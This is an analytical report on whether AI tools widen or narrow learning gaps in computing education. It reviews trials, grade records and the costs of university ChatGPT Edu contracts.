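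The contrast between countries is stronger than that figure suggests. Participation in all the other countries fell by about 5 points, so the effect of the offer differed by about 20 points. By a rough calculation, the p-value for this difference is 0.007, or about 0.1 after the same correction. The difference is worth following up, but chance could still explain it.

Using the tool also seems unlikely to have caused the rise, because only 16 of the 111 learners used GPT-4. At the rate of the group without access, about 31 of the 111 would have taken the exam, 16 fewer than actually did. For use of the tool to explain that difference, all 16 users would have to have taken the exam and would otherwise have skipped it. The announcement may have encouraged people who did not use the tool, and Nie and colleagues point out that people in emerging markets tend to trust AI more. If the announcement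 explains the rise, access to GPT-4 did not narrow the gap.

Exam participation doesn't measure learning, and about a quarter of the narrowing came from lower participation in the other countries. The learners in poorer countries had also found and joined an online course, so they probably had better equipment than many students there. Researchers would need about 600 such learners in each group to have the usual 80% chance of detecting a rise half as large.

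### Disabled students

AI tools could remove obstacles that have little to do with programming. A blind student could ask a chatbot to describe a diagram in an assignment. A student who finds typing painful could say aloud what a function should do instead of dictating every bracket, and a dyslexic student could ask a chatbot to rewrite a long error message in short sentences.

The interface can also create new obstacles. A sighted student can glance at a code assistant's suggestion and ignore it, but a blind student may use a screen reader, which turns on-screen text into speech or braille. Announcing every suggestion interrupts the student's work, but if the screen reader announces none, the student may not know that help is available. In *Beyond the Hype*, one educator reports that dictation fails when the software misrecognises a student's speech.

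Usage limits may affect disabled students more. On ChatGPT's free plan, a blind student who uploads every diagram for a description would have fewer uploads left for other work than a sighted classmate, and so less chance to learn from the same plan.

Autistic students may be unfairly suspected of using AI. *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* mentions anecdotal evidence that both people and detectors mistake autistic writing styles for AI-generated text. This evidence is much weaker than the tests with non-native English writers, but a detector's result is a poor basis for accusing either group.

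Tests that ban AI are harder to design fairly when a student uses AI as an accessibility aid. If the ban covers every AI tool, a blind student may lose the description of a diagram as well as help with the code, and the mark will partly measure whether the student could see the question. The teacher can avoid this by providing a written description of the diagram.

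## When students have the same tool, who learns more from it?

Two students can use the same AI tool for the same number of hours, in the same language, and still learn different amounts from it. Computing researchers have mostly looked for this benefit gap by comparing students with more and less preparation. There are equally good reasons to expect AI to narrow or widen the distance between these two groups.

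### Two mechanisms that pull in opposite directions

AI may narrow gaps between students by giving all of them help that only some had before. A student whose sister is a programmer could already ask her why a loop never ends, while a classmate without such contacts had to wait for office hours. The classmate therefore gains more from a chatbot, which gives the first student little more than faster answers.

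In *The Effects of Generative AI on Computing Students' Help-Seeking Preferences*, Hou, Mettille and colleagues (2024) surveyed 47 computing students at North American universities in 2023 and interviewed eight more. Several interviewees described drawbacks to asking people for help. One complained of long queues for help in hard courses, and another felt bad about asking friends repeatedly and might stop. Only 47% of those surveyed were comfortable asking a question in front of other students, while 68% were comfortable asking ChatGPT. But 66% were comfortable asking an instructor or teaching assistant privately, so ChatGPT's advantage was mainly over asking in public.

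This can narrow gaps only if students who lacked help also benefit from the chatbot's answers. Less experienced interviewees worried that they couldn't tell right answers from wrong ones. An interviewee with considerable programming experience tried ChatGPT's solutions and discarded those that didn't work. Another student kept regenerating answers to the same question, while more confident users reworded their questions or added context. Hou and colleagues suggest that students who can do this benefit disproportionately. They did not measure learning, and eight interviews can't establish who benefits most. But the interviews are a good illustration of the second mechanism, that AI may reward a skill well-prepared students already have.

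*Verified, not generated* (2026), a study of AI study materials in a university course, argues that who learns more depends on who checks the AI's answers. Checking takes subject knowledge, time and confidence, which weaker students have least of. If students have to check the material themselves, AI should help the stronger ones most, but if a tutor checks it first, weaker students should benefit too. The paper also cites an experiment with Kenyan entrepreneurs in which an AI mentor had no effect on average, because low performers did worse with it and high performers did better.

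Both mechanisms can operate at once. Suppose a chatbot answers ten questions a week that a beginner would not otherwise have asked, but only two for an experienced classmate, who can ask friends. If the beginner can make good use of 30% of the answers and the classmate 90%, the beginner gains 3 useful answers a week and the classmate 1.8, so the gap between them narrows. If the beginner can use only 10%, the beginner gains 1 and the gap widens. These numbers are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones.

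### Watching beginners work with AI

In *The Widening Gap*, the best-known study of the second mechanism, Prather, Reeves and colleagues (2024) observed 21 of the 27 students in an introductory C++ course at a small American university. Each student had 35 minutes to write a program that reads a series of numbers and reports whether more of them are positive or negative. They could use GitHub Copilot and ChatGPT, and had to think aloud while an eye tracker recorded where they looked.

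All but one of the students finished, taking between 5 and nearly 30 minutes. The fastest student named three variables, and Copilot then suggested the whole loop. The student read it, compared it with the task and accepted it. Another student accepted a Copilot suggestion for a fixed set of variables and came to think the program would only receive four numbers, although the task set no such limit. This student wrote nearly the same code four times and took 25 minutes. Both students finished with a correct program.

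Prather and colleagues identified three new difficulties that came with the AI tools: suggestions interrupted students' thinking, suggestions led them towards wrong solutions, and some students fell behind in the course material without realising it. Students with lower course grades had more of these difficulties (r = −0.503). With only 21 students, a rough 95% confidence interval runs from −0.77 to −0.09, so the true relationship could be strong or almost absent. This was also one of many correlations in the study, which raises the risk that it arose by chance.

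The students also had difficulties that researchers had documented before these tools existed, such as misunderstanding the problem. These difficulties correlated with grades to almost the same degree (r = −0.482), so weaker students had more trouble of both kinds. Because everyone in the study had AI, the study cannot show whether AI widened the gap between weaker and stronger students.

Students who had difficulties reportedly accepted 34.1% of Copilot's suggestions, compared with 24.5% for the others. This fits the idea that weaker students are less able to reject bad advice, but the averages seem to contain a mistake. Averages calculated from the paper's list of students are 32.5% and 25.1%. The published figures can be reproduced only by counting the student who failed to finish, and who had five difficulties, as having none. The corrected difference of about 7 points could easily be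 due to chance. Four of the ten students with difficulties accepted fewer suggestions than the average student without any.

A study of 21 students can show how students get into trouble with AI in more detail than a large survey can. This one also gives a reason to distrust students' accounts of their own use. One student described using ChatGPT "more like a personal tutor than an answer solver" and asked it for instructions without the full answer, but then skipped most of the instructions and copied the code that came with them. The sample is too small to show how common such behaviour is. The students also didn't take a test without AI afterwards, so the study has no evidence on whether the gap in learning widened.

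### Five ways of working in a randomised trial

In *Learning behavior accounts for background-related advantage in AI-assisted education*, Yi, Xie and colleagues (2026) ran a trial with both a group without AI and an exam without AI. Of the 318 university students in the trial, 81 took a short Python course and the rest took a course in game theory. The Python students had programmed before, but not in Python. Of these students, 54 were randomly given access to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, and the other 27 had no AI.

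Everyone first took a short test of prior knowledge. They then studied for 40 minutes, did an assignment for 20 minutes, reviewed for 20 minutes and sat a 20-minute exam. The Python exam had eight programming problems. The AI group could use GPT-4o while studying, doing the assignment and reviewing, but nobody could use it in the exam.

Yi and colleagues then used the chat logs from the assignment to sort the students with GPT-4o into five behaviours.

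| Behaviour | What the student mostly did | Python students | Game theory students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstention | Did not use the AI | 5 | 33 |
| Rote adoption | Asked for answers without trying first | 28 | 47 |
| Active trial | Tried the problem before asking | 16 | 47 |
| Verification | Checked or questioned the AI's answers | 5 | 7 |
| Error correction | Found and fixed the AI's mistakes | 0 | 24 |

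GPT-4o made almost no errors on the Python course's assignment, and no students corrected any. The ability to spot a wrong answer could therefore hardly have mattered there, and the students differed mostly in whether they tried the problem themselves. Spotting errors may be becoming less important in introductory work more generally as models improve, but a student who asks for the answer straight away still misses the practice.

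Students who asked for answers without trying did better on the assignment than the group without AI, but showed little benefit in the exam. Those who tried first or checked the answers had higher exam scores. In Python, students with more prior knowledge were more likely to try first or check (p = 0.046). Students from higher-ranked universities showed a similar pattern, but it was not significant (p = 0.127). On most of the later, harder Python problems, more than 80% of students went straight to the AI for an answer. Beginners find more problems hard, which could be one reason they copy more.

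The trial's main result is an estimate of how much of the link between background and exam score behaviour accounts for. Yi and colleagues calculated it in three steps:

1. They divided students into low, middle and high prior knowledge. Among Python students with GPT-4o, each step up went with 2.75 more exam points.
2. They repeated the calculation while holding behaviour constant, with abstention and rote adoption as one category and the other behaviours as a second. Each step up then went with 1.88 more points.
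3. The link had shrunk by 0.87 points, which is 31.7% of the original 2.75.

Behaviour accounted for about 31% of the link in Python, whether the measure was prior knowledge or university ranking (30.5% for ranking). In game theory, it accounted for 18.9% and 13.7% on the two measures. These shares are imprecise. The confidence interval for the 0.87 points runs from 0.03 to 2.11, so behaviour could account for almost none of the link or for most of it.

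Yi and colleagues assigned the AI at random, but students chose for themselves whether to try a problem before asking for help. Conscientious students are probably more likely to try first, and would probably also do well in an exam after studying without AI. Some of the 31% may therefore reflect conscientiousness, and teaching other students to try first might raise their scores by less than the figure suggests.

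The 31% also refers to differences in students' exam scores, not in how much they gained from AI. Better-prepared students tend to do better in a Python exam anyway. The published coefficients imply that each step up in prior knowledge went with about 1.70 more points in the group without AI and 2.75 in the group with it. The difference of 1.05 points is the trial's estimate of how much more students gained from AI with each step up in prior knowledge, and it was not statistically significant. The difference in gains by university ranking in Python was not significant either, and both estimates for game theory were close to zero.

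All four estimates pointed towards larger gains for students with stronger backgrounds. Their agreement is weaker evidence than four independent results would be, because the two measures of background describe the same students. The null results are also weak evidence that the benefits were equal. If half of the 81 Python students counted as well prepared, a trial of that size would have the usual 80% chance of detecting a difference in benefit only if it were very large, at about 1.3 standard deviations. To have the same chance of detecting a difference of 0.3 standard deviations, researchers would need about 1,400 students, split evenly between AI and no AI and between better and worse prepared.

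Yi and colleagues also excluded 24 of the original 105 students in the Python group after the sessions. Eleven had used Python features that suggested cheating. The other 13 had scored zero and made no serious attempt at even the easiest exam problem. If some of those 13 were beginners who gave up, the trial provides weaker evidence about the students whom AI is most likely to leave behind.

### Who gained in other programming studies

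In *AI Meets the Classroom*, Lehmann, Cornelius and Sting (2024) found that gains depended on prior knowledge. In two laboratory experiments, people learned Python with or without a chatbot. The chatbot had no significant effect on learning overall, but it increased learning for students with more prior knowledge and reduced it for those with less.

This result is exploratory because the hypotheses Lehmann and colleagues preregistered were about whether AI raises or lowers learning in general, not about which students gain. The trial by Yi and colleagues comes closest to retesting the result. Its estimates are in the same direction but are too imprecise to settle the question.

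How much time students have may also matter. *Not Everyone Wins with LLMs* (2025) studied students on a postgraduate data science course who did their assignments with Google's Gemini. Students with more technical experience did better when they had plenty of time, but time limits seemed to remove that advantage. Perhaps everyone in a hurry submits roughly what the AI produces, while experienced students with more time can improve on it. If so, a gap that appears in homework might not appear in a short laboratory session. Students had Gemini throughout, though, so these results only show how well they did with its help.

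In the same course, students' ratings of their own familiarity with AI were not enough to predict success. In *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide*, however, skill in working with AI did predict who gained. The difference may be because people can feel familiar with AI without being good at using it.

A third result suggests that students with no experience of AI gain the most. In *Evaluating the Effectiveness of LLMs in Introductory Computer Science Education*, Lyu, Wang and colleagues (2024) followed 50 students through an introductory Python course in autumn 2023. One group could use CodeTutor, a chatbot based on GPT-3.5, and the other could not use any such tool. From the initial test to the final score, the CodeTutor group improved by 12.5 points on average, while the other group fell by 3.2. In exams without the tool, the CodeTutor group still improved by 7.3 points.

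Within the CodeTutor group, students who had never used a chatbot before finished 18.9 points ahead of the others, after adjustment for subject, gender and race (p = 0.032). But only 11 students in the study were new to these tools, and Lyu and colleagues had deliberately spread them across both groups, so the estimate rests on perhaps five or six people. It is also suspiciously large. It implies a final score of 112.6 for the study's reference student, a white woman majoring in computer science, if she was new to AI, which is possible only because the course awarded bonus points.

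The comparison included only students who had CodeTutor, so even a precise estimate would not show who gained more from it. Students who had not tried ChatGPT by autumn 2023 may already have been stronger students. Students new to AI may also have years of programming experience, so the result has little bearing on prior preparation.

### Why it matters whether AI helps or harms

A benefit gap can arise whether AI helps beginners or harms them. Suppose AI raises experienced students' exam marks by 6 points and beginners' by 2. The gap in marks grows by 4 points, but taking the tool away would leave beginners worse off. The gap also grows by 4 points if AI lowers experienced students' marks by 1 point and beginners' by 5, but in that case beginners would be better off without the tool. Teachers therefore need to know the effect on each group as well as the difference between groups, and recent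 experiments have produced conflicting results even for the average effect.

Bergh and Vassar (2026), in *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT*, found that students learned less when they programmed with ChatGPT than with ordinary web search. They had computing undergraduates at an Australian university write three short C programs using one or the other, and analysed results from 55 of them. The ChatGPT group scored an average of 0.89 out of 1 on the programs, compared with 0.69 for the web search group. All the students then answered ten questions about programming concepts and their own solutions, without seeing their code. The ChatGPT group did worse immediately (0.41 against 0.53) and again two days later (0.39 against 0.52). They did not forget significantly faster, so they had learned less in the first place.

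Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, found a learning gain outside programming. They had 211 undergraduates at Middlebury College study blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing and write an essay about it. On a test taken without AI straight afterwards, students who had been allowed to use AI scored 7.2 percentage points higher than the others, who averaged 56.3%. A week later they were 3.9 points ahead (p = 0.068).

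The first of these gains may be partly due to cheating, because more students in the AI group broke the test rules. When Contractor and Reyes left out students who admitted breaking them, the gain fell from 0.28 to 0.15 standard deviations. They found no rule-breaking in the second test, so cheating does not explain the smaller gain a week later.

The two experiments differed in much more than their subject.

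| | Bergh and Vassar | Contractor and Reyes |
|---|---|---|
| Main task | Complete three programs | Learn about a topic and write an essay |
| Time with AI | 16.4 minutes | About 32 minutes |
| Time without AI | 24.1 minutes | About 33 minutes |
| Test without AI | Open questions on concepts and the student's own code | Multiple-choice questions on the topic |

Time may explain much of the disagreement. Bergh and Vassar's ChatGPT group worked for almost eight minutes less. If we divide the scores after two days by the minutes worked, the ChatGPT group remembered about as much per minute as the others. This calculation is crude, since some questions covered general concepts that students may have known already. But it suggests that students could learn as much per minute with AI, or even more, and still end up knowing less because they finish sooner. That loss would still matter, since students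 doing homework usually stop when the program works.

The tasks also gave students different kinds of practice. In the Middlebury experiment, students with AI spent less of their time writing and more of it reading and searching, which prepared them well for a test of facts. In a programming exercise, students get their practice by writing the code. Lehmann and colleagues found that Python students who had the chatbot solve exercises for them covered more topics but understood each one less well. Those who asked it for explanations understood each topic better but didn't cover more. A test that covers many topics in little depth could therefore show a gain from AI where a deeper test would show a loss.

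The questions in the Australian experiment may also exaggerate the loss. One asked students to recall a line of their own code immediately after the session, and 85% of those without AI did so accurately, compared with 48% of those with ChatGPT. People remember less of what they did not write, but that doesn't necessarily make them worse at writing the next program. Teachers would most want to know how well students solve a new programming problem without AI, and neither experiment tested that.

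Other research on programming is just as divided. Bergh and Vassar describe an earlier experiment in which AI helped beginners write better Python but made no significant difference to what they retained. Contractor and Reyes mention one in which developers who used AI to learn an unfamiliar programming library did substantially worse on a later test without AI. *A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (2026) combined ten studies of programming education and found an average effect of 0.14 standard deviations, with a confidence interval from −0.18 to 0.47, so the average effect could be anything from modest harm to considerable benefit. In some of the ten studies, students could use AI during the test, so the average mixes assisted with independent performance.

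How students use AI may matter more than its average effect. In the chat logs, Contractor and Reyes found that 61% of the students with AI chats used it only to work alongside them, mostly by asking for explanations, while 9% used it only to do the work for them. A week later, the first group scored 0.24 standard deviations above students without AI, and the second scored 0.24 below. Neither difference was significant, and the second group probably had only about seven students. Students in both groups had also chosen how to use the tool, as in the trial by Yi and colleagues.

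Contractor and Reyes list six randomised experiments, in various subjects, in which all learners had the same AI tool but some were steered towards doing more of the thinking themselves, for example with written guidance or a guardrailed tutor. Test scores rose in four of the six, by 0.13 to 0.78 standard deviations. So if beginners learn less from AI because they copy more, teachers may be able to close at least part of that gap by changing the habit.

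## Have grade gaps widened since students began using AI?

Most of the experiments on who learns more from AI lasted a few hours and involved a few hundred people at most. University records cover many thousands of students over whole semesters, going back to before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. If AI has helped well-prepared students more than others, or harmed weaker ones, these records may show a widening gap in grades.

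### How to look for a change

Grades were already rising before 2022, so researchers estimate AI's effect by comparing courses that rely on take-home work, where AI can help a lot, with courses that rely on supervised exams. Suppose weaker students' average grade rises by 0.20 points in take-home courses and by 0.15 in exam courses. General grade inflation should raise both, so the estimated effect of AI is the extra 0.05. This method, called difference-in-differences, assumes that without AI, grades in both kinds of course would have changed by the same amount. If the same calculation for stronger students gives 0.10, then AI has widened the gap between the groups in take-home courses by an estimated 0.05 points.

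The pandemic makes it difficult to compare grade gaps before and after students began using AI. Universities moved teaching and exams online in 2020, many teachers probably graded more leniently, and courses were still returning to normal when ChatGPT appeared. Teachers have also changed their assessments since. At Princeton, scheduled take-home final exams fell from 168 to 49 between spring 2025 and spring 2026, according to *What exam scores can and cannot prove about unauthorized AI assistance* (2026). Such large changes to exams make it hard to tell how AI affected grades. Grades earned with AI also reflect how well students perform with assistance more than how well they perform independently.

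### Grades at a large university, by prior preparation

*Generative AI Availability, Grades, and Student Satisfaction at a Large University* (Zumel Dumlao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examines records from a public university in the American Midwest from fall 2016 to fall 2025. Its main sample has about 1.2 million enrolments by 122,663 students in 1,391 courses.

The researchers measured a course's exposure to AI as the share of the final grade that came from unsupervised work. A course with 40% for homework, 20% for a written project and 40% for a closed-book exam would score 0.6. A language model extracted these shares from syllabi, and its exposure scores differed from those of human coders by 0.06 on average. The researchers used each course's 2019 syllabus so that teachers' later responses to the pandemic or AI could not alter the measure.

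Their model of a student's grade in a course is:

grade = student + course + semester + β₁ × exposure × (2023 or later) + β₂ × exposure × (2020 to 2022) + error

The first three terms account for differences between students, differences in how generously courses are graded, and the general rise in grades. β₁ is how much more grades changed in a fully exposed course than in an unexposed one, from the years before the pandemic to the years since ChatGPT's release. If the pandemic's effects had worn off by 2023, β₁ is the effect of AI. If they persisted in full, the pandemic years are the right baseline and the effect is β₁ − β₂. Zumel Dumlao and colleagues treat these two estimates as the ends of a range.

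For all students together, the estimates were 0.010 and 0.071 on a four-point grade scale, and only the second was significant. Both are small compared with the 0.3 difference between a B and a B+.

The researchers then ranked students by how their first-semester grades compared with those of classmates in the same courses, and ran the model separately for the top, middle and bottom thirds. The table shows the extra change in grades in fully exposed courses.

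| Prior preparation | Pandemic years against 2016–2019 | 2023–2025 against 2016–2019 | 2023–2025 against pandemic years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bottom third | −0.115 | −0.062 | 0.053 |
| Middle third | −0.067 | −0.020 | 0.047 |
| Top third | −0.014 | 0.032 | 0.046 |
| Top minus bottom | 0.101 | 0.094 | −0.007 |

None of the estimates for the three groups in the last two columns is statistically significant. The gap between the top and bottom thirds widened by 0.094 points if the pandemic's effects had worn off, but hardly changed if they persisted. These results differ partly because a gap of about the same size had already opened during the pandemic, as the first column shows. AI can't have created that gap, although it might have kept it from closing.

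The study could still have missed a sizeable widening. Treating the thirds as independent, a rough calculation from the standard errors gives a 95% confidence interval for the widening of −0.06 to 0.25 points if the pandemic's effects had worn off, and −0.12 to 0.11 if they persisted. A widening of 0.25 points would be most of a letter-grade step in a fully exposed course, and about half as much in a course of average exposure. The widening would have to be about 0.22 points under the first assumption, or 0.16 under the second, for the study to have the usual 80% chance of detecting it.

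Other measures of preparation give less reason to suspect a large widening. When Zumel Dumlao and colleagues grouped students by admission test scores, their estimate of the widening fell from 0.094 to 0.024. They also measured how much grades rise with those scores. Before the pandemic, students who scored 300 points higher on the SAT, an American admission test, averaged about 0.62 grade points more than others in the same course. The confidence intervals for the change in this gap extend to a widening of about 0.08 points in fully exposed courses, or about 0.14 among students who applied while the university still required test scores.

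This evidence is of limited use for computing. The syllabus archive contained no computer science courses, and the comparison by thirds includes only students who entered university before ChatGPT's release. Those still enrolled in 2024 or 2025 had mostly finished their introductory courses, so the study can't show what happened to beginners who had AI from their first week.

Students who withdraw get no grade, so withdrawals could also hide a gap. The researchers found no significant change in withdrawals, but a large relative increase is still possible. Only about 2.4% of enrolments ended in withdrawal, and one of the two estimates was a rise of 1 percentage point, with an interval from roughly −0.2 to 2.2.

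### Where grades have moved closer together

Studies at two other universities found that grades had become more alike. Chirikov (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Grade Inflation*, examined 319 courses at a university in Texas and measured each course's exposure to AI as the share of its tasks that involved writing or coding. In a course with only such tasks, the share of A grades rose by 13 percentage points more than in a course with none. The spread of grades within exposed courses also shrank.

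The increase was concentrated in courses where homework counted for more of the grade. If students had learned more, grades should also have risen where exams counted for more, so Chirikov concludes that AI was doing some of the students' work. His data don't include individual students, so they can't show who received the extra A grades. They also show almost nothing about programming, because only about 21 of the courses had coding tasks. The estimate for coding alone was 3 points, with an interval from about −22 to 28.

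Hausman, Rigbi and Weisburd's study of an Israeli university, *Generative AI’s Impact on Student Achievement and Implications for Worker Productivity*, found that AI raised grades most for lower-performing students. Zumel Dumlao and colleagues note that the average gain was only 0.6 to 1.3 points out of 100 and was no longer significant in the strictest comparisons. Hausman and colleagues also report possible losses in traditional skills. If they are right, weaker students could be falling behind in what they can do without AI even as their grades catch up.

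### An introductory course built around Copilot

*Integrating Large Language Models and Evaluating Student Outcomes* (Vadaparty, Smith and colleagues, 2025) describes an introductory programming course at the University of California, San Diego, in which everyone could use GitHub Copilot for free. The course taught students to write prompts, test code and break large problems into parts, and put less weight on writing code from scratch. Exams made up 55% of the grade, and students took most of them without Copilot. Three open-ended projects, done with Copilot, made up 10%.

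The final exam included seven questions that researchers had earlier given to students in several countries. The 535 students who answered most of these did about as well as the international average, and 11% better at explaining in plain English what a piece of code does. This suggests that students could still learn to read code in a course that used AI heavily, but the comparison is weak because the university's students may have started out stronger than average.

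Vadaparty and colleagues also had background data and scores for 207 of the 556 students, which made it possible to compare groups. The table gives the difference in marks associated with each characteristic, holding the others constant, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Characteristic | Exams, mostly without AI | Projects, with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women and non-binary students | −1.9 (−5.2 to 1.3) | −0.5 (−5.3 to 4.2) |
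| First-generation students | −2.3 (−6.2 to 1.6) | −3.6 (−9.4 to 2.1) |
| Low income | −1.9 (−5.7 to 1.9) | 1.6 (−4.0 to 7.1) |
| English as a second language | −0.5 (−4.1 to 3.2) | −1.2 (−6.5 to 4.2) |
| Black, Latino, Native American or Pacific Islander | −8.4 (−12.0 to −4.8) | −2.5 (−7.9 to 2.9) |
| Prior programming experience | 3.2 (0.0 to 6.4) | 0.6 (−4.1 to 5.3) |

The exam gap by ethnicity is large and would easily remain statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons, but the advantage of prior experience (p = 0.049) would not. The differences by gender, income and family background were not statistically significant, though gaps of 5 or 6 points are still possible.

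Vadaparty and colleagues describe the exam gaps as similar to those in earlier research. They did not compare the gaps with those on exams from the same course before Copilot, so the 8.4-point gap may have grown, shrunk or stayed the same.

They also conclude that projects reduce gaps between groups, which is a generous reading of the results. Most students got high marks on the projects, which left little room for differences, and the interval for the ethnicity gap includes values nearly as large as the gap in the exams. The project marks also measured only how students performed with assistance.

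### Records from other programming courses

Average marks in programming courses have changed little. *Three Years with Classroom AI in Introductory Programming* (2026) compares yearly groups of students, including one from before generative AI, and finds similar final grades and no significant difference in assignment scores. But students could resubmit an assignment until it passed every test, so their assignment scores would have been high with or without AI.

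*Allowing Generative AI in CS1 with Code Review Interviews* (2026) reports that average exam scores in a version of CS1 that allowed AI were within about 2.4% of those in fall 2023 and fall 2024, with no significant differences. All three groups took the course after ChatGPT's release, so the study compares course policies more than the years before and after AI. Average scores can also stay the same while the gap widens, if stronger students gain and weaker ones lose.

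Marks can stay near perfect while students change how they work. In *Changes in Coding Behavior and Performance Since the Introduction of LLMs*, Zhang, Goldstein and colleagues (2026) followed one unchanged assignment in a mostly postgraduate course at Carnegie Mellon University through five semesters before ChatGPT and five after. Nearly everyone got full marks almost every semester. But between fall 2022 and spring 2025, the total number of lines students changed before reaching a final solution rose almost tenfold. We would expect this if students were pasting in AI code, which the course prohibited, but Zhang and colleagues can't prove that they were.

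The most revealing records are from a second programming course at Purdue University. Racovan, May and colleagues (2026), in *Argus*, describe a program that scores homework for signs of AI use, such as language features the course has not taught or many new lines appearing within a minute or two. They ran it on homework from six spring semesters and compared each student's average AI-use score with their results in supervised written exams.

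| Spring semester | Average AI score | Correlation with exam results |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 1.1 | 0.16 |
| 2022 | 0.5 | Near zero |
| 2023 | 2.0 | Near zero |
| 2024 | 1.8 | −0.24 |
| 2025 | 4.2 | −0.45 |
| 2026 | 11.9 | −0.54 |

In 2026, staff also reviewed students' work by hand and flagged 267 of the 584 who had taken the first midterm exam. Flagged students averaged 61.9% across the exams, compared with 73.5% for the others. Students with one flagged assignment averaged 69.4%, and those with eight or more averaged 54.4%.

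These figures don't show that AI lowered anyone's exam results. Weaker students may use AI more because they find the homework harder, and might have scored 61.9% without it. The correlation was about as strong for the first midterm (−0.52) as for the second. If AI use were steadily eroding students' skills, the correlation might be expected to strengthen, so this is weak evidence that weaker students were choosing to use more AI. Part of the increase since 2022 arises because few students showed signs of AI use before then, so there was little to correlate with exam scores.

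Homework has become a poor guide to which students are struggling. Students who took the first midterm but no later exam had higher AI scores than those who stayed (19.5 versus 11.4 in 2026). If the weakest students leave, the exam results of those who remain will understate the gap.

### How unchanged grades can hide a growing gap

Suppose that homework and a supervised exam each count for half of the final mark in a course. Suppose also that AI changes nothing for stronger students, but leads weaker students to hand in better homework and learn less.

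| Group | Homework | Supervised exam | Final mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger students, before and after AI | 90 | 80 | 85 |
| Weaker students, before AI | 70 | 60 | 65 |
| Weaker students, after AI | 85 | 45 | 65 |

The gap in final marks stays at 20 points while the exam gap grows from 20 to 35. Grading on a curve could hide the change even without homework, because giving the top 30% an A every year produces the same grade distribution however much the students know.

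Supervision matters because students behave differently without it. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) uses records from an online mathematics platform. After ChatGPT's release, students' time on word problems that AI could easily solve fell by 11.6% in unsupervised assessments, relative to time on graph problems that it couldn't. Supervised assessments showed no such change.

*Synthetic Fluency and Epistemic Offloading in Undergraduate Mathematics* (2025) uses two measures to detect the problem. The first is each student's homework score minus their exam score, which in the invented course rises from 10 to 40 for weaker students and stays at 10 for stronger ones. The second is the rank correlation between homework and exam scores, which falls when good homework no longer predicts a good exam score.

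Both are useful warnings, but neither shows that a gap in learning has grown. If weaker students' homework scores had risen from 70 to 85 while their exam scores stayed at 60, the difference between their homework and exam scores would have grown from 10 to 25 points, even if the exam gap between weaker and stronger students had not changed.

The better measure is the gap in supervised exam scores between groups defined by information from before the course, such as prior grades or family background. Researchers would have to track this gap over several years, using the same or equally hard questions, and report how many students in each group withdrew. They would have about an 80% chance of detecting a change of 0.19 standard deviations in the gap if they had four years of comparable exams before AI and four after, from a course with 500 students a year, a third of them first-generation.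 Many universities already have these records, but nobody seems to have published such a comparison for introductory programming by gender, ethnicity or income.

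## What happens when a university buys AI access for everyone?

Several large universities have bought AI access for all their students. Many chose ChatGPT Edu, the university version of ChatGPT, and gave fairness as one of their reasons. The latest university-wide contracts at four American universities cost between about $2 and $39 per person per year, but the price often doesn't include the coding agents that computing students need for large projects.

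### What the contracts cost

California State University (CSU), with 22 campuses, has OpenAI's largest contract with a university, according to Local News Matters. It paid about $17 million for the 18 months to June 2026. Public records quoted in LAist's *CSU renews contract with OpenAI, meaning three more years of ChatGPT* show about $1.9 million for 40,000 users in the first six months, then $15 million for 500,000 users over the next year. The annual price per user therefore fell from about $95 to $30. The renewed contract covers up to 675,000 users for three years at $13 million a year, or about $19 per user annually, and CSU can cancel it each year.

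In November 2026, the University of California (UC) announced a one-year, $1.2 million contract for ChatGPT Edu and Codex. *University of California Gives 300,000 Students Free ChatGPT and Codex* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the contract covers more than 300,000 students and 265,000 staff, or about $2 per person. The staff figure may be too high because the contract excludes UC's hospitals and clinics, but even counting only students, the price would be about $4 per person.

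The University of Colorado (CU) pays $2 million a year for 100,000 users, according to its *ChatGPT Edu soon to be available for eligible CU faculty*. The University of Southern California, a private university, pays the most per person of the four, at $3.1 million a year for 80,000 users, according to the Daily Trojan's *USC’s ChatGPT Edu subscription costs $3.1 million per year, provost says* (2026).

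| University | Price per year | People covered | Price per person | Advanced models and coding agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of California | $1.2 million | About 565,000 | $2 | Codex without its monthly fee, but advanced models need paid credits |
| California State University | $13 million | Up to 675,000 | $19 | No usage limits given in its FAQ |
| University of Colorado | $2 million | Up to 100,000 | $20 | Codex may cost extra |
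| University of Southern California | $3.1 million | 80,000 | $39 | Includes an unstated amount of advanced credits |

These prices are per person entitled to use the tool, so the price per actual user is higher. CSU has about 533,000 students and staff, and its limit of 675,000 leaves room for graduates, who keep access for up to a year. If half of the 533,000 use ChatGPT Edu, CSU pays about $49 per user.

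UC's $1.2 million contract covers only the basic models, which helps explain its low price. Credits for the advanced models cost extra, at a 20% discount. For computing students, the most valuable part of the deal may be that OpenAI waived a Codex fee of $10 per user per month. If 10,000 people would otherwise have paid that fee all year, the waiver is worth as much as the whole contract. But students would presumably still need credits to use advanced models in Codex.

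Colorado's licence has a similar gap. It gives users what the university calls "foundational functionality". CU Boulder, one of the university's four campuses, expects this to match ChatGPT Plus in features and limits, except for Codex and ChatGPT Work, which it planned to introduce in August 2026 or later, possibly for a fee. A student in an introductory course would get roughly the same chat access as a Plus subscriber, but one in a project course might still have to pay for Codex, the coding agent.

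### How a licence can still ration

"Unlimited" access often applies only to the standard models. In *Announcing USC's Adoption of ChatGPT Edu*, Brink, Guzman and Shapiro (2025) promised unlimited access to everyone at the University of Southern California, but the provost later described the price as including "advanced credits", so some features are evidently metered. The Daily Gamecock (2025), the University of South Carolina's student newspaper, reported that students there could use GPT-5 without limit in 2025, but that more advanced models drew on credits the university had bought in advance.

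UC Davis' *New ChatGPT Edu Agreement Offers Expanded Features, Lower Cost, New Terms* gives the clearest account of usage limits. It covers faculty and staff licences, which cost $144 a year and predate UC's systemwide contract, so students may get different terms. Each user gets unlimited use of the basic models. They also get three images and five Deep Research queries (long, automated literature searches) in any 24 hours, and 100 credits a week. Codex, advanced models and any extra images or research queries use those credits.

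How much a student could do with 100 credits a week depends on the task. Suppose that a small fix with Codex takes 5 credits, a new feature across several files takes 30, and unused credits expire each week. A student with four weeks to build an application with eight features and 30 small fixes would need 390 credits, just under the total of 400. But a student who left six of the features until the last week would need 180 credits for those alone, and the week's allowance would cover only three of them.

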